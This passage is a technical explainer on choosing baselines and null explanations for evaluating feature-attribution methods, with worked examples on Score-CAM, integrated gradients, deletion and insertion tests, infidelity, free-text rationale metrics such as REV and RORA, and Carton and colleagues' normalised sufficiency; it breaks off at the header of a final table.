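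| Score of the blank image | P, direct weights | Q, direct weights | P, softmax | Q, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.54 |

With direct weights, Q ranks first when the blank image scores 0, and P ranks first when it scores 3.5. When it scores 6, both sums are negative, so the final ReLU makes the map blank. The softmax columns don't change with the blank image's score, so the softmax version compares the feature maps only with one another. It gives a feature map a positive weight even if its masked image scores worse than the blank one.

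Both versions are in use. *Interpretability methods*, in the documentation of the popular PyTorch library TorchCAM, gives the softmax formula for Score-CAM and two of its successors, SS-CAM and IS-CAM. The library's Score-CAM has no setting for the blank image, and with the softmax it doesn't need one. In *Visualizing convolutional neural network for classifying gravitational waves from core-collapse supernovae*, Sasaoka, Koyama and colleagues (2023) write Score-CAM without the softmax and use a black image as the blank. In their formula, the network's output on a black spectrogram affects the map unless the network gives the class a probability of zero there.

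Wang and his co-authors chose the softmax because the scores vary unpredictably in size from one forward pass to the next. In a picture of a dog and a cat that the model classified as a dog, the map for "cat" covered both animals without the softmax but only the cat with it. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, Score-CAM had an Average Drop (lower is better) of 31.5 per cent, compared with 47.8 per cent for Grad-CAM. Average Drop masks the image much as Score-CAM does to compute its weights, so it may favour Score-CAM somewhat.

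The formula in the Score-CAM paper rescales each feature map without an $\varepsilon$ in the denominator, so an all-zero feature map gives NaN. Unless the code handles this case, a single NaN in the softmax then makes every weight NaN.

*Poly-CAM* (2022) also measures how much the class score falls when the mask hides the feature map's region and leaves the rest visible. This fall corresponds to comprehensiveness and the earlier measurement to sufficiency, and one of the paper's variants sums the two.

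### Features that match the reference

The factor $x_i - x'_i$ in integrated gradients is 0 for any feature that already has its reference value, so that feature gets no attribution, however much the model relies on it. With a black reference, black pixels get zero even if they make up the object. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this on a photograph of a killer whale, where the map leaves out the black parts of the animal. A reference of another colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour.

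The article also gives the medical example of a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient has a reading of 0, which would be fatal, and the reference input is all zeros, integrated gradients gives blood sugar no importance.

Values close to the reference also receive small attributions. A model that adds the brightness of two pixels, one dark (0.1) and one bright (0.9), gives both the same weight, but their attributions depend on how far each one is from the reference.

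| Reference | Dark pixel | Bright pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| White (1) | −0.9 | −0.1 | −1.0 |

In *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (2024), integrated gradients with a black reference missed the hull of a boat and the top of a boot under altered brightness or saturation. The paper argues that such biases come from the reference rather than the trained model.

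Score-CAM can have the same problem. If masking fades pixels to black, a mask that keeps only a black object and removes its light background produces an entirely black image. This image gets the same score as a black blank image, so with direct weights the feature map that located the object gets a weight of 0.

An image of zeros is not always black, either. Wang and his co-authors subtract the average ImageNet colour from each image before they run the model, and they set the blank image to 0. If they set it to 0 after the subtraction, the blank image is a dull grey, and Score-CAM cannot detect features of that colour.

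Giving no credit to a feature that matches the baseline may or may not be a fault, depending on the data. A feature that really is absent should get no credit. For handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues use an all-zero reference because the background is black. For DNA sequences, they use the expected frequencies of the four letters or average over shuffled copies. They advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against.

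### Blur, noise and averages over the data

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several references for photographs. The maximum-distance reference removes the blind spot by giving each pixel the value farthest from its own. But it contains a lot of information about the original, so it represents missing information poorly. A blurred copy looks more like missing information to a person, but a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes under blurring and so gets little attribution. Uniform random noise isn't blind to any particular colour, although some noisy pixels will match the input by chance.

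Averaging over many references solves the problem of chance matches. Expected gradients draws the references from the training data and averages the attributions. Few training photographs are black at exactly the same pixels as the object, so a black object can get credit. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) derives the form completeness takes in this case: the attributions add up to $f(x)$ minus the mean output over the references. Averaging also requires more samples before the sum converges.

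The article tested the references on 1,000 photographs that the Inception V4 network classified correctly. One test replaced the highest-ranked pixels with either an average value or a blurred copy and recorded how fast the logit fell. The training-data and uniform references did better than most of the others. The blurred reference did equally well when the test also used blur, which may be because both used the same replacement values. A second test removed a box around the attribution map's centre of mass. All the references performed similarly on this test and only slightly better than random noise, possibly because the object is usually near the middle of the photograph.

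The article does not name a best reference. Its tests used 500 samples for every method, although constant references need fewer, and did not vary the amount of blur or noise. According to the article, removing pixels also creates images unlike the training data, so the logit may fall because the image is unusual.

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of explainer. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested integrated gradients and two variants that replace its straight-line path with other paths. It scored them on 500 ImageNet photographs using DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score, where higher is better.

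| Explainer | Zero reference | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Changing the reference from zero to a blurred copy nearly doubles the score of integrated gradients and moves it from last place to second. The paper's method is the least sensitive to the reference, but it comes second when the reference is the mean colour. A comparison that used the default zero for every explainer would give only the results in the first column.

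### References chosen from the model or the data

Some later methods use a reference that is uninformative to the model, whether or not it looks blank to a person. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, uses gradient ascent to search for the input on which the model's class probabilities are as even as possible. Each model gets one such reference, which is used for every input. On small artificial datasets where Tan knew which features determined the label, the references that gave the most accurate attributions were close to those with the most even probabilities.

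*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) recommends a reference that lies within the data distribution and on the decision boundary between classes. In its demonstration, a reference inside the distribution gave only positive attributions, while one outside gave both positive and negative attributions. Getting only positive attributions is weak evidence of quality, since a feature that counts against the class should get a negative attribution.

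Staying within the data does address another weakness of the zero reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the line from an all-zero image starts with inputs unlike any in the training data. Training doesn't constrain the gradients there, but integrated gradients still includes them in the attribution.

Using either Tan's reference or a point on the decision boundary changes the total divided among the features. In a two-class model, both give an output of 0.5, so the attributions for "you are an idiot" would add up to 0.40 instead of 0.85. They would explain why the model chose "attack" over "no attack" rather than account for nearly the whole output. With 1,000 classes and even probabilities, the reference output is only 0.001, so subtracting it hardly matters.

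Integrated gradients gives zero attribution to features that match the reference, which can be useful in medicine. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes a counterfactual reference, a version of the patient's data without the disease. A perfect counterfactual differs from the real data only in the diseased features, so all other features get zero attribution. Real counterfactuals are approximate, but the paper proves that the possible error in the attributions shrinks as the reference approaches the perfect one. Generating a convincing healthy version of each patient's data is the difficult part.

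### Changing the attribution and changing its grade

All these methods subtract the output on a blank input while computing the attribution, so the choice of blank can change the map. In the Score-CAM example with direct weights, raising the blank image's score from 0 to 3.5 moved P ahead of Q. A deletion test would then remove different pixels first, and the heatmap would look different.

The null score is subtracted after the explainer has finished. For the insulting comment, this lowered the sufficiency score from 0.55 to 0.40 but did not change the selected words.

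The second correction is still needed when the explainer measures from a blank input. With a masked reference, the attributions for the friendly comment add up to only 0.03, so they already exclude the model's default prediction. But the sufficiency metric still includes it, so the evaluator has to subtract the null score from the score of the top-ranked words.

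## Choosing the null explanation to subtract

A null explanation must be in a form the metric can score. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness score a set of features, so an empty set works. Deletion, insertion and AOPC need the features in ranked order, which a blank map does not provide. Localisation metrics need a position in the image, and infidelity uses the attribution values.

### Empty and random selections

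For sufficiency, an empty selection leaves the model with an empty input, so under ERASER's convention the null score is the null difference, $f(x) - f(\varnothing)$. For comprehensiveness, an empty selection always scores 0, so subtracting its score has no effect. A random selection of the same size as the explainer's is a more useful null explanation there.

For sufficiency, a random selection is also a stricter null explanation than an empty one. Suppose the comment classifier gives "attack" a probability of 0.85 on "idiot" alone and 0.05 on any other single word of "you are an idiot". The average probability for a randomly chosen word is then 0.25. An explainer that picks "you" does as well as an empty selection but worse than a random one.

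Subtracting the score of a random selection of the same size can change how explanations rank. Shanklin and colleagues point out that shifting and rescaling a metric preserves its ranking of explanations as long as the two constants do not depend on the explanation. The score of an empty selection meets this condition, but the score of a random selection changes with the number of words. Suppose that any pair of words containing "idiot" leaves a probability of 0.88 and any other pair leaves 0.05. A random pair contains "idiot" half the time, so it averages about 0.47. Before subtraction, "you" and "idiot" together score 0.88, and "idiot" alone scores 0.85. After subtraction, the pair scores 0.41 and "idiot" alone scores 0.60. An evaluator can avoid penalising length by comparing explanations of equal length.

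*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) uses a tougher comparison, random search, which tries many random selections on the model and keeps the one with the best score. For the insulting comment, the best of four random words leaves a probability of 0.60 on average, and the best of ten leaves 0.80. Hase and his co-authors tested methods including LIME and integrated gradients on six text datasets, allowing each the same amount of computation. Only their own method, Parallel Local Search, consistently beat random search, by up to 20.8 points.

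Random search uses the model's output to choose the words, so it is not a null explanation. It is better treated as an alternative method that takes little compute. An explainer can score well above a random selection and still score below random search, in which case someone who wanted only a high sufficiency score would do better to use random search.

### Random orders

For deletion, insertion and AOPC, the evaluator scores several random orders and uses their mean as the baseline. Averaging more orders makes the baseline more precise. If the scores of random orders on an image have a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of the mean is about 0.03 with ten orders and 0.01 with a hundred. This error shifts every explainer's score on that image by the same amount, so it can change whether an explainer appears to beat chance but not the gaps between explainers.

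The evaluator also has to decide whether to shuffle pixels or patches. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues argue in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019) that removing random pixels loses very little information because the surrounding pixels remain. Removing pixels in random order may therefore keep the class probability high for longer than removing patches in random order. An explainer that marks large, smooth regions could beat the random pixel order partly because its ranking removes whole regions at a time. Shuffling patches about the same size as those regions makes the comparison fairer.

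Reversing a random order gives another random order, so deletion and insertion both test the model on inputs that keep a random subset of features, with subsets of every possible size. If both curves include both end points and use the same replacement value, their expected areas are equal. A metric that subtracts deletion from insertion, such as DiffID in the previous section, then has an expected null score of 0 without any correction.

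Such a metric can still be unreliable even if its null score is 0. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff proposed the difference, under the name Symmetric Relevance Gain, to make rankings less dependent on the replacement value. Picard and colleagues tested it on 12 explainers with 10 replacement schemes and found that the rankings still changed with the scheme. They suggest the original tests looked stable because those tests left out the schemes that remove the most information.

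### Random and centred points

Localisation metrics check whether a map highlights the object a person marked in the image. In the pointing game, an explainer scores a hit if its highest-valued pixel falls inside the object's box. The probability that a random point scores a hit is the fraction of the image the box covers. A blank map has no single highest pixel, so code that takes the first of the tied pixels selects the top left corner, which is usually a miss.

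The centre of the image is often a stronger null than a random point, because photographers tend to put the object there. Suppose boxes cover 30 per cent of the image on average, 70 per cent of them include the centre, and an explainer hits 75 per cent of the time. Its normalised score is 0.45/0.70 = 0.64 against a random point but only 0.05/0.30 = 0.17 against the centre, so most of its apparent skill could come from a general preference for the middle.

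Another version of the metric measures the share of the map's total value that lies inside the box. A constant non-zero map scores the fraction of the image's area that the box covers, and an all-zero map gives 0/0, which is undefined.

Whichever version the evaluator uses, the box shows where a person sees the object, not what the model relies on. Yeh and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment by controlling what the model used. Each input had a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one model that relied only on the picture and another that relied only on the caption. For the second model, a metric that rewarded highlighting the bird would have penalised an accurate map.

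Sixteen people then looked at the explanations and tried to tell which half the model had used. With two options, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

| Explanation | People's accuracy | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| The explanation with the lowest possible infidelity | 0.88 | 0.00 |

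An accuracy of 0.53 is barely better than guessing. On the normalised scale it is 0.06, while the best explanation scores 0.76.

### The zero vector under infidelity

Infidelity, the metric in the last column, is the expected squared error when an attribution predicts changes in the output. The evaluator draws a random perturbation $I$, subtracts it from the input and compares the actual change in output with the change that the attribution vector $\Phi$ implies:

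$$\text{INFD}(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(I^\top\Phi - \big(f(x) - f(x-I)\big)\right)^2\right].$$

The term $I^\top\Phi$ multiplies each feature's perturbation by its attribution and adds up the results. For the zero vector this term is 0, so the null score is

$$\text{INFD}(0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(f(x) - f(x-I)\big)^2\right],$$

the mean squared change in the output. Take $f(x) = 2x$ at $x = 1$, with a perturbation that sets $x$ to 0 half the time and otherwise leaves it alone. The output falls by 2 half the time, so the zero vector scores $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2^2 = 2$. An attribution of $a$ scores $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-2)^2$.

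| Attribution | Infidelity | Normalised score, with 0 as the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 4.5 | −1.25 |
| 5 | 4.5 | −1.25 |

If the correct attribution is 2, the zero vector scores better on infidelity than an attribution of −1, which has the wrong sign, and better than an attribution of 5, which has the right sign but is 2.5 times too large. Many explainers produce values that are meaningful only as a ranking, and these can score worse than the zero vector just because of their scale. Evaluators should therefore fit a scaling factor before testing such an explainer with infidelity.

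With 0 as the limit, the normalised score is $1 - \text{INFD}(\Phi)/\text{INFD}(0)$. This closely resembles the $R^2$ of a regression, except that the baseline is zero instead of the mean.

A score of 0 may be unattainable when features interact. The two-input network in the previous section, $f = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$, outputs 1 unless both inputs are missing. Suppose both inputs are 1 and the perturbation removes each independently half the time. The output changes only when both are removed, which happens a quarter of the time, so the null score is 0.25. The gradient map is the zero vector, so it also scores 0.25. Integrated gradients assigns 0.5 to each input and scores 0.125. Yeh and colleagues derive a formula for the best possible attribution, which amounts to a least-squares fit of the output changes to the perturbations. Here it assigns 1/3 to each input and scores about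 0.083. Integrated gradients therefore closes half the gap between the null score and 0, but three quarters of the gap between the null score and the best possible score.

The best attribution in this example gives both inputs the same value, so it is blank in the sense that it doesn't rank them. For infidelity, only the zero vector is uninformative, because any other constant map predicts a definite change in output. Favoring a map that ranks nothing becomes a serious weakness when the metric uses a single fixed perturbation that removes everything at once. Yeh and colleagues show that any attribution with the right total is then optimal. For "you are an idiot", the total is 0.85, so giving each of the four words 0.2125 achieves a perfect infidelity of 0 without distinguishing "idiot" from "an". The evaluator has to vary the perturbation to detect this.

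Knowing the null score would make published infidelities easier to interpret. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, gradients scored 15.99, integrated gradients 16.03 and guided backpropagation (another gradient method) 15.99. KernelSHAP, an explainer that estimates Shapley values, scored 5.78. The results table has no row for the zero vector, so a reader can't tell whether 16 is better than the null score. The three gradient methods might all be close to it, since their scores are nearly the same. Infidelity also depends on how much the output varies, so the gradients' score of 0.25 on ImageNet doesn't mean that the ImageNet maps are more accurate.

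### A perfect score for a constant explainer

On max-sensitivity, one of the metrics in LATEC, any map that never changes gets a perfect score, not only an all-zero one. For changes to the input of at most a small distance $r$, Yeh and colleagues define the metric as

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(f, y) - \Phi(f, x)\|.$$

An attribution map that is the same for every input has a sensitivity of 0, which is the best possible score. Using it as the null makes the denominator of the normalised score 0, so the correction does not work. Yeh and colleagues call this constant explanation "vacuous" and treat sensitivity as only a partial measure of quality.

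They propose lowering sensitivity only if infidelity falls too. SmoothGrad, which averages an explainer's maps over noisy copies of the input, reduced the max-sensitivity of gradients on handwritten digits from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. They conclude that moderate smoothing can make explanations more stable and more faithful.

However, shrinking a bad attribution towards zero also lowers infidelity. In the $f(x) = 2x$ example, changing the attribution from −1 to 0 lowers infidelity from 4.5 to 2, even though the new attribution is blank. Averaging maps with opposite signs also shrinks their values, so part of the improvement on the digits could come from moving closer to the zero vector. Comparing 1.84 with the zero vector's infidelity would help check this.

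### How the null score depends on the replacement value

The perturbation in the $f(x) = 2x$ example replaced $x$ with 0. A different replacement value changes the null score.

| Replacement value | Zero vector | Attribution of −1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.125 | 2.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| −1 | 8 | 18 | 2.25 |

The null score varies by a factor of 16 with the replacement value, but the ratio stays the same because the model is linear and has only one feature. Dividing by the null score does not remove the effect of the replacement value for models that saturate. For $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$, replacing $x$ with 0 half the time gives a null score of 0.5. Replacing it with 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the zero vector is exactly right, the null score is 0, and the ratio is undefined.

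Picard and colleagues tested 11 replacement schemes for images on 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50 classifier. Some schemes fill the removed area with a single colour, such as black, a random colour, or the mean or median of the dataset. Others use random noise, shuffle the pixels or scramble the image's frequencies. The choice of scheme affected the deletion ranking but barely changed the insertion ranking.

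They do not count insertion's stability in its favour. They measured how unusual an image is for the model by the distance between the model's internal features for that image and those for the nearest training image. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images close to it. Insertion starts from a canvas with no image content, so it favours explainers that quickly restore something the model can recognise. On a vision transformer, with 6,000 explanations and nine schemes, insertion was slightly less stable and deletion was as unstable as before.

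Subtracting the score of a random order would not fix this. A random order and an explainer's order start from the same unusual canvas, but their images stop being unusual at different rates, so the difference between their scores still depends on how the model reacts to unusual images.

According to Picard and his co-authors, a good replacement value should remove information without making the image too unusual. None of the existing schemes did both well. Inpainting, which uses a generative model to fill the gap with plausible content, can fail to remove the evidence. In their example, a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the explainer correctly marks the snow, the inpainting model fills the gap with more snow. If the whole image were removed, the model would have to generate an entire picture, and the null score would depend on that picture.

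They recommend making one image for the model under test and using it for every input. An optimiser adjusts the image until the layer before the output returns only zeros, so the class scores come only from the output layer's fixed biases. The optimiser also keeps the strength of each frequency at the average for real images, which helps the result resemble a photograph. In their tests, this image balanced removing information with staying close to the training data better than the other schemes did.

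Evaluators should still measure the null score with this image, because the biases can favour some classes and the optimiser may not reach exactly zero. Each model also needs its own image, which makes scores harder to compare between models. The tests measured the two properties of the replacement image, which is weaker evidence than showing that using the image ranks explainers correctly on a model whose reasoning is known.

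### What determines the output on an empty input

Using an empty selection assumes that $f(\varnothing)$ is meaningful. Hase and colleagues give an example where it may not be. Suppose someone trains the language model BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, then explains its predictions by replacing words with a mask token. Every stripped input becomes a single mask token, which never appeared in the training data. The model's output on it depends mostly on the model's prior (the tendencies it has before it learns from the data), the random starting weights and the training settings.

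A common objection to stripped inputs is that an evaluator can't tell whether the output fell because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase and his co-authors reject this objection for a single trained model, since removing the features is clearly what changed its output. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but on stripped inputs it also reflects accidents of training.

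These accidents could change the normalised score a lot. Suppose two models are trained with different random seeds but are otherwise identical, and they agree on every real comment. Both give "no attack" a probability of 0.98 on the full friendly comment and 0.97 on the words the explainer selected. On an empty text, the first model gives 0.95 and the second gives 0.60. The explainer's normalised sufficiency is then 0.67 for the first model and 0.97 for the second. Retraining with a few seeds would show how much $f(\varnothing)$ varies.

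Hase and colleagues instead propose counterfactual training, in which every batch also contains a copy of each example with the same label but most of its words removed. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points across the six datasets, and the models performed much better on stripped inputs. When the remaining words give little evidence of the label, a model trained this way can reduce its training error by predicting how common each class is, which is a sensible default output.

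However, the copies keep between 5 and 50 per cent of the words, so the model never trains on an empty input. Anyone who plans to subtract the score of an empty selection should also add fully stripped examples. This approach also requires control over training, so an auditor explaining an existing model can't use it.

### When the explainer and the metric share a blank

An explainer has an advantage if its reference input matches the value the metric uses to replace removed features. For $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.9$, integrated gradients with a black reference (0) gives attributions of 1.5 and 0.9, so it ranks $x_1$ first. With a mid-grey reference (0.5), it gives 0 and 0.4, so it ranks $x_2$ first. The table shows the mean output over the two removal steps of a deletion test, where lower is better.

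| Replacement value | Black reference | Mid-grey reference | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Mid-grey | 2.20 | 2.00 | 2.10 |

Each version scores better than a random order when the metric uses that version's blank, and worse than random when it uses the other version's blank. Subtracting the null score can't remove this advantage, because both versions have the same null score in each row.

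Yeh and colleagues prove a more general result for infidelity, that the optimal explainer depends on the perturbation. A metric's perturbation therefore gives some explainers an advantage before the test begins. When single features change very slightly, the best attribution is the gradient. When features are removed one at a time, it matches occlusion, which records how much the output falls when each feature is hidden. A particular distribution over sets of features leads to Shapley values, and SHAP had the lowest infidelity in a check with that distribution.

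A fair comparison would set the reference input separately from the replacement value and repeat the test with several replacement values, including at least one that no explainer uses. If an explainer scores best only when the reference input matches the replacement value, the result is weak evidence of how it would score under another definition of removal.

### Written rationales and leaked labels

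Some models explain their answers in sentences called free-text rationales. An evaluator can score a rationale by how much it helps a second model predict the answer. A rationale that merely repeats the answer would then score very well, so what counts as helpful depends on the choice of null explanation.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, use a vacuous rationale as the null. It turns the question and its answer into a statement. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", it is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They train one evaluation model, $g'$, to predict the answer $y$ from the vacuous rationale $b$ alone and another, $g$, to predict it from $b$ and the real rationale $r$ together. The score is

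$$\text{REV}(x, y, r) = \log g(y \mid r, b) - \log g'(y \mid b).$$

A positive score means the rationale adds information that supports the answer, and a score near 0 means it adds nothing beyond the restatement. If the probability of the answer rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the score (with natural logarithms) is 0.59.

Chen and colleagues compared REV with two earlier metrics, LAS and RQ, which measure how much a rationale improves prediction accuracy over the question alone. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, vacuous rationales scored high on both earlier metrics but low on REV. People who rated rationales for 230 of the questions preferred those from a model that answered before explaining to those from a model that explained first. REV also scored the answer-first model's rationales higher, but LAS and RQ did not.

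REV does not measure whether the answer is right. On another set of commonsense questions, GPT-3 was correct 77 per cent of the time and Google's LaMDA 59 per cent, yet their reasoning had average REV scores of 0.92 and 0.99 respectively. Both models usually produced reasoning that supported whatever answer they gave.

In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that subtracting a vacuous rationale does not solve the problem of leaked labels. The vacuous rationale contains the answer, so $g'$ may already predict it with near certainty. The highest possible REV score is $-\log g'(y \mid b)$, so if $g'$ gives the answer a probability of 0.98, no rationale can score more than about 0.02. The friendly comment limited the sufficiency score in the same way.

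They define the quality of a rationale as the information it gives about the answer beyond the question, after excluding the part that leaks the answer:

$$S(R) = I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \setminus R_L \to Y \mid X).$$

Here $X$ is the question, $Y$ the answer, $R$ the rationale and $R_L$ its leaking part. $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the information that a given family of models can use. The null explanation is now the question with no rationale.

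Separating the leak from the rest of a sentence is difficult, so RORA approximates it in three steps:

1. A small model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone, and integrated gradients finds the words it relies on most. A small model is more likely to pick up giveaways than reasoning.
2. A language model rewrites those words to fit each possible answer, while the label in the training data stays the same.
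3. The evaluation model trains on all the versions with a penalty for relying on anything that differs between them.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions. The second column of the table shows the results with the same null as RORA but without the three steps.

| Rationale | Question as null, leaks included | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
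| The same facts plus the answer | 0.673 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer restated | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Only RORA gives the facts roughly the same score with and without the answer and scores both versions above the two empty rationales. REV gives its highest score to the answer alone. The columns use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a column.

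REV did much better on ECQA, where it scored the human rationales at 0.284 and the answer alone at −0.010. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the answer options, which change with every question. REV's evaluation models aren't given the question separately, so a statement of the answer doesn't always reveal which option is correct. The weakness is therefore worst when the same few labels apply to every question, as they do in most classification tasks.

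RORA's scores also correlated better with people's ratings of machine-written rationales on StrategyQA than REV's did (0.36 compared with 0.05). That correlation is still modest, and the method needs tuning because a very strong penalty in the third step pushed all the scores towards 0, including those of good rationales.

The three columns measure different things about the same text. The score with leaks included measures how much the rationale helps someone guess the answer. REV measures what the rationale adds once the answer has been stated, and RORA measures what it adds to the question apart from giving the answer away.

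### Null explanations by metric

| Metric | Null explanation | Null score | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Empty selection | $f(x) - f(\varnothing)$ | The output on an empty input may be an accident of training |
| Comprehensiveness | Random selection of the same size | Mean drop over random selections | The null score changes with the length of the explanation |
| Deletion, insertion, AOPC | Random order | Mean score over many orders | The result depends on the replacement value and on what the evaluator shuffles |
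| Insertion minus deletion | Random order | 0 on average, with a shared replacement value | Rankings still change with the replacement value |
| Pointing game | Random or central point | Chance that the point falls in the box | The box may not show what the model uses |
| Infidelity | Zero vector | $\mathbb{E}[(f(x) - f(x-I))^2]$ | Attributions on the wrong scale can do worse than the zero vector |
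| Max-sensitivity | Any constant map | 0, the best possible | Normalisation is impossible |
| REV | Question and answer restated | About 0 | The restatement may leave no room to improve |
| RORA | Question with no rationale | 0 | The evaluator may miss leaks or discard real reasoning |

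## Normalising sufficiency and comprehensiveness by the empty input

Researchers in text classification usually correct sufficiency and comprehensiveness by comparing them with the scores of an empty or fully selected text. Carton and colleagues introduced this procedure in the paper that contains the friendly WikiAttack comment. They asked how well human rationales, the words a person highlighted as evidence for a label, score on metrics designed for machine explanations. Researchers often treat these highlights as the correct answer when they grade an explainer, so low scores would cast doubt on either the highlights or the metrics.

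### Human rationales before the correction

Carton and his co-authors used six datasets. WikiAttack, SST (snippets of film reviews) and Movie (full reviews) involve labelling a single text, while MultiRC, FEVER and E-SNLI pair a text with a question or a claim. On each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, a random forest, an LSTM (an older kind of neural network for sequences) and RoBERTa (a pretrained transformer).

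RoBERTa was the most accurate model, but human rationales were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or the random forest on five of the six datasets. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that human rationales suit weaker models better.

The differences between classes in WikiAttack were just as puzzling. Annotators highlighted almost nothing in the harmless comments, yet for RoBERTa these near-empty rationales were more sufficient than the much longer ones for personal attacks. The near-empty rationales had low comprehensiveness, as expected, since removing them deletes almost nothing.

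Both results can arise when a model's output on the full text is close to its output on no text. Suppose a weak model gives a review's label a probability of 0.62 on the full text, 0.55 on the highlighted words and 0.50 on an empty text. The highlights get a sufficiency of 0.93. A strong model might give 0.99, 0.85 and 0.50, for a sufficiency of 0.86. The weak model's score is higher only because removing all the text lowers its output by just 0.12, compared with 0.49 for the strong model.

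### The null difference and the two normalised scores

Carton and his co-authors call this room the null difference, and they set it to zero if it is negative:

$$\text{NullDiff}(x) = \max\big(0,\; f(x) - f(\varnothing)\big).$$

They then normalise their versions of the two metrics, in which higher is better for both:

$$\text{NormSuff}(R) = \frac{\text{Suff}(R) - \text{Suff}(\varnothing)}{1 - \text{Suff}(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{NormComp}(R) = \frac{\text{Comp}(R)}{\text{Comp}(\text{all words})}.$$

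Both denominators equal the null difference, because selecting no words for sufficiency and removing every word for comprehensiveness leave the same empty text. Both scores are then clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

The formula for sufficiency becomes simpler without the clipping. Suff$(R)$ is then $1 - f(x) + f(x_R)$ and Suff$(\varnothing)$ is $1 - f(x) + f(\varnothing)$. Subtracting one from the other cancels both the 1 and $f(x)$, which leaves

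$$\text{NormSuff}(R) = \frac{f(x_R) - f(\varnothing)}{f(x) - f(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{NormComp}(R) = \frac{f(x) - f(x \setminus R)}{f(x) - f(\varnothing)}.$$

NormSuff is the share of the distance from the empty output to the full output that the selected words cover on their own. NormComp is the share lost when those words are removed. NormComp equals 1 minus the NormSuff of the remaining words, so the two scores are on the same scale, unlike the raw scores. In the weak model above, raw sufficiency cannot fall below 0.88 unless the selected words do worse than the empty input, and raw comprehensiveness cannot rise above 0.12 unless the remaining words do.

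Dividing by the null difference can reverse the order of two examples. In the table below, the model is equally confident on both full texts but has very different outputs on an empty one.

| | Friendly comment | Insulting comment |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Rationale only | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Empty text | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Sufficiency | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Null difference | 0.03 | 0.90 |
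| Normalised sufficiency | 0.33 | 0.78 |

The friendly comment's rationale adds 0.01 to a default of 0.95. The insult's rationale adds 0.70, most of what the full text adds, to a default of 0.08. The order reverses because the two texts have different null differences. Two explanations of the same text would keep their order under the unclipped formula, by Shanklin and colleagues' argument about constants.

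### What normalisation changed from class to class

Carton and his co-authors normalised RoBERTa's scores separately for each class. This sharply lowered the sufficiency of the no-attack rationales in WikiAttack. They conclude that these rationales are barely more informative to the model than an empty selection, which also fits the rationales' low comprehensiveness.

That conclusion is about information, not the annotators' accuracy. When the null difference is positive, an empty rationale gets a NormSuff of 0 even if the annotators were right to highlight nothing.

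In FEVER, removing the highlighted evidence lowered the model's output more for claims the evidence refuted than for claims it supported. After normalisation, the two classes scored about the same. Carton and his co-authors infer that model bias caused the original gap. Suppose removing the evidence lowers the output by 0.45 for "refutes" and 0.25 for "supports", and the null differences are 0.90 and 0.50. NormComp is then 0.50 for both classes, so the rationales account for the same share of what the model got from the text.

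In Movie and MultiRC, comprehensiveness remained higher for the negative class ("negative" reviews and "false" answers). Carton and his co-authors argue that model bias can't explain these gaps. They suggest that the meaning of the task and the way the model learned it together make negative evidence harder to replace.

This inference is too strong, because dividing by the null difference doesn't fully remove a bias on the probability scale. For example, a two-class model might have a bias of 1 logit towards "supports". One claim has evidence worth 4 logits for "supports" and another has evidence worth 4 logits for "refutes". In each case, the rationale contains half the evidence.

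| Probability of the predicted class | "Supports" | "Refutes" |
|---|---|---|
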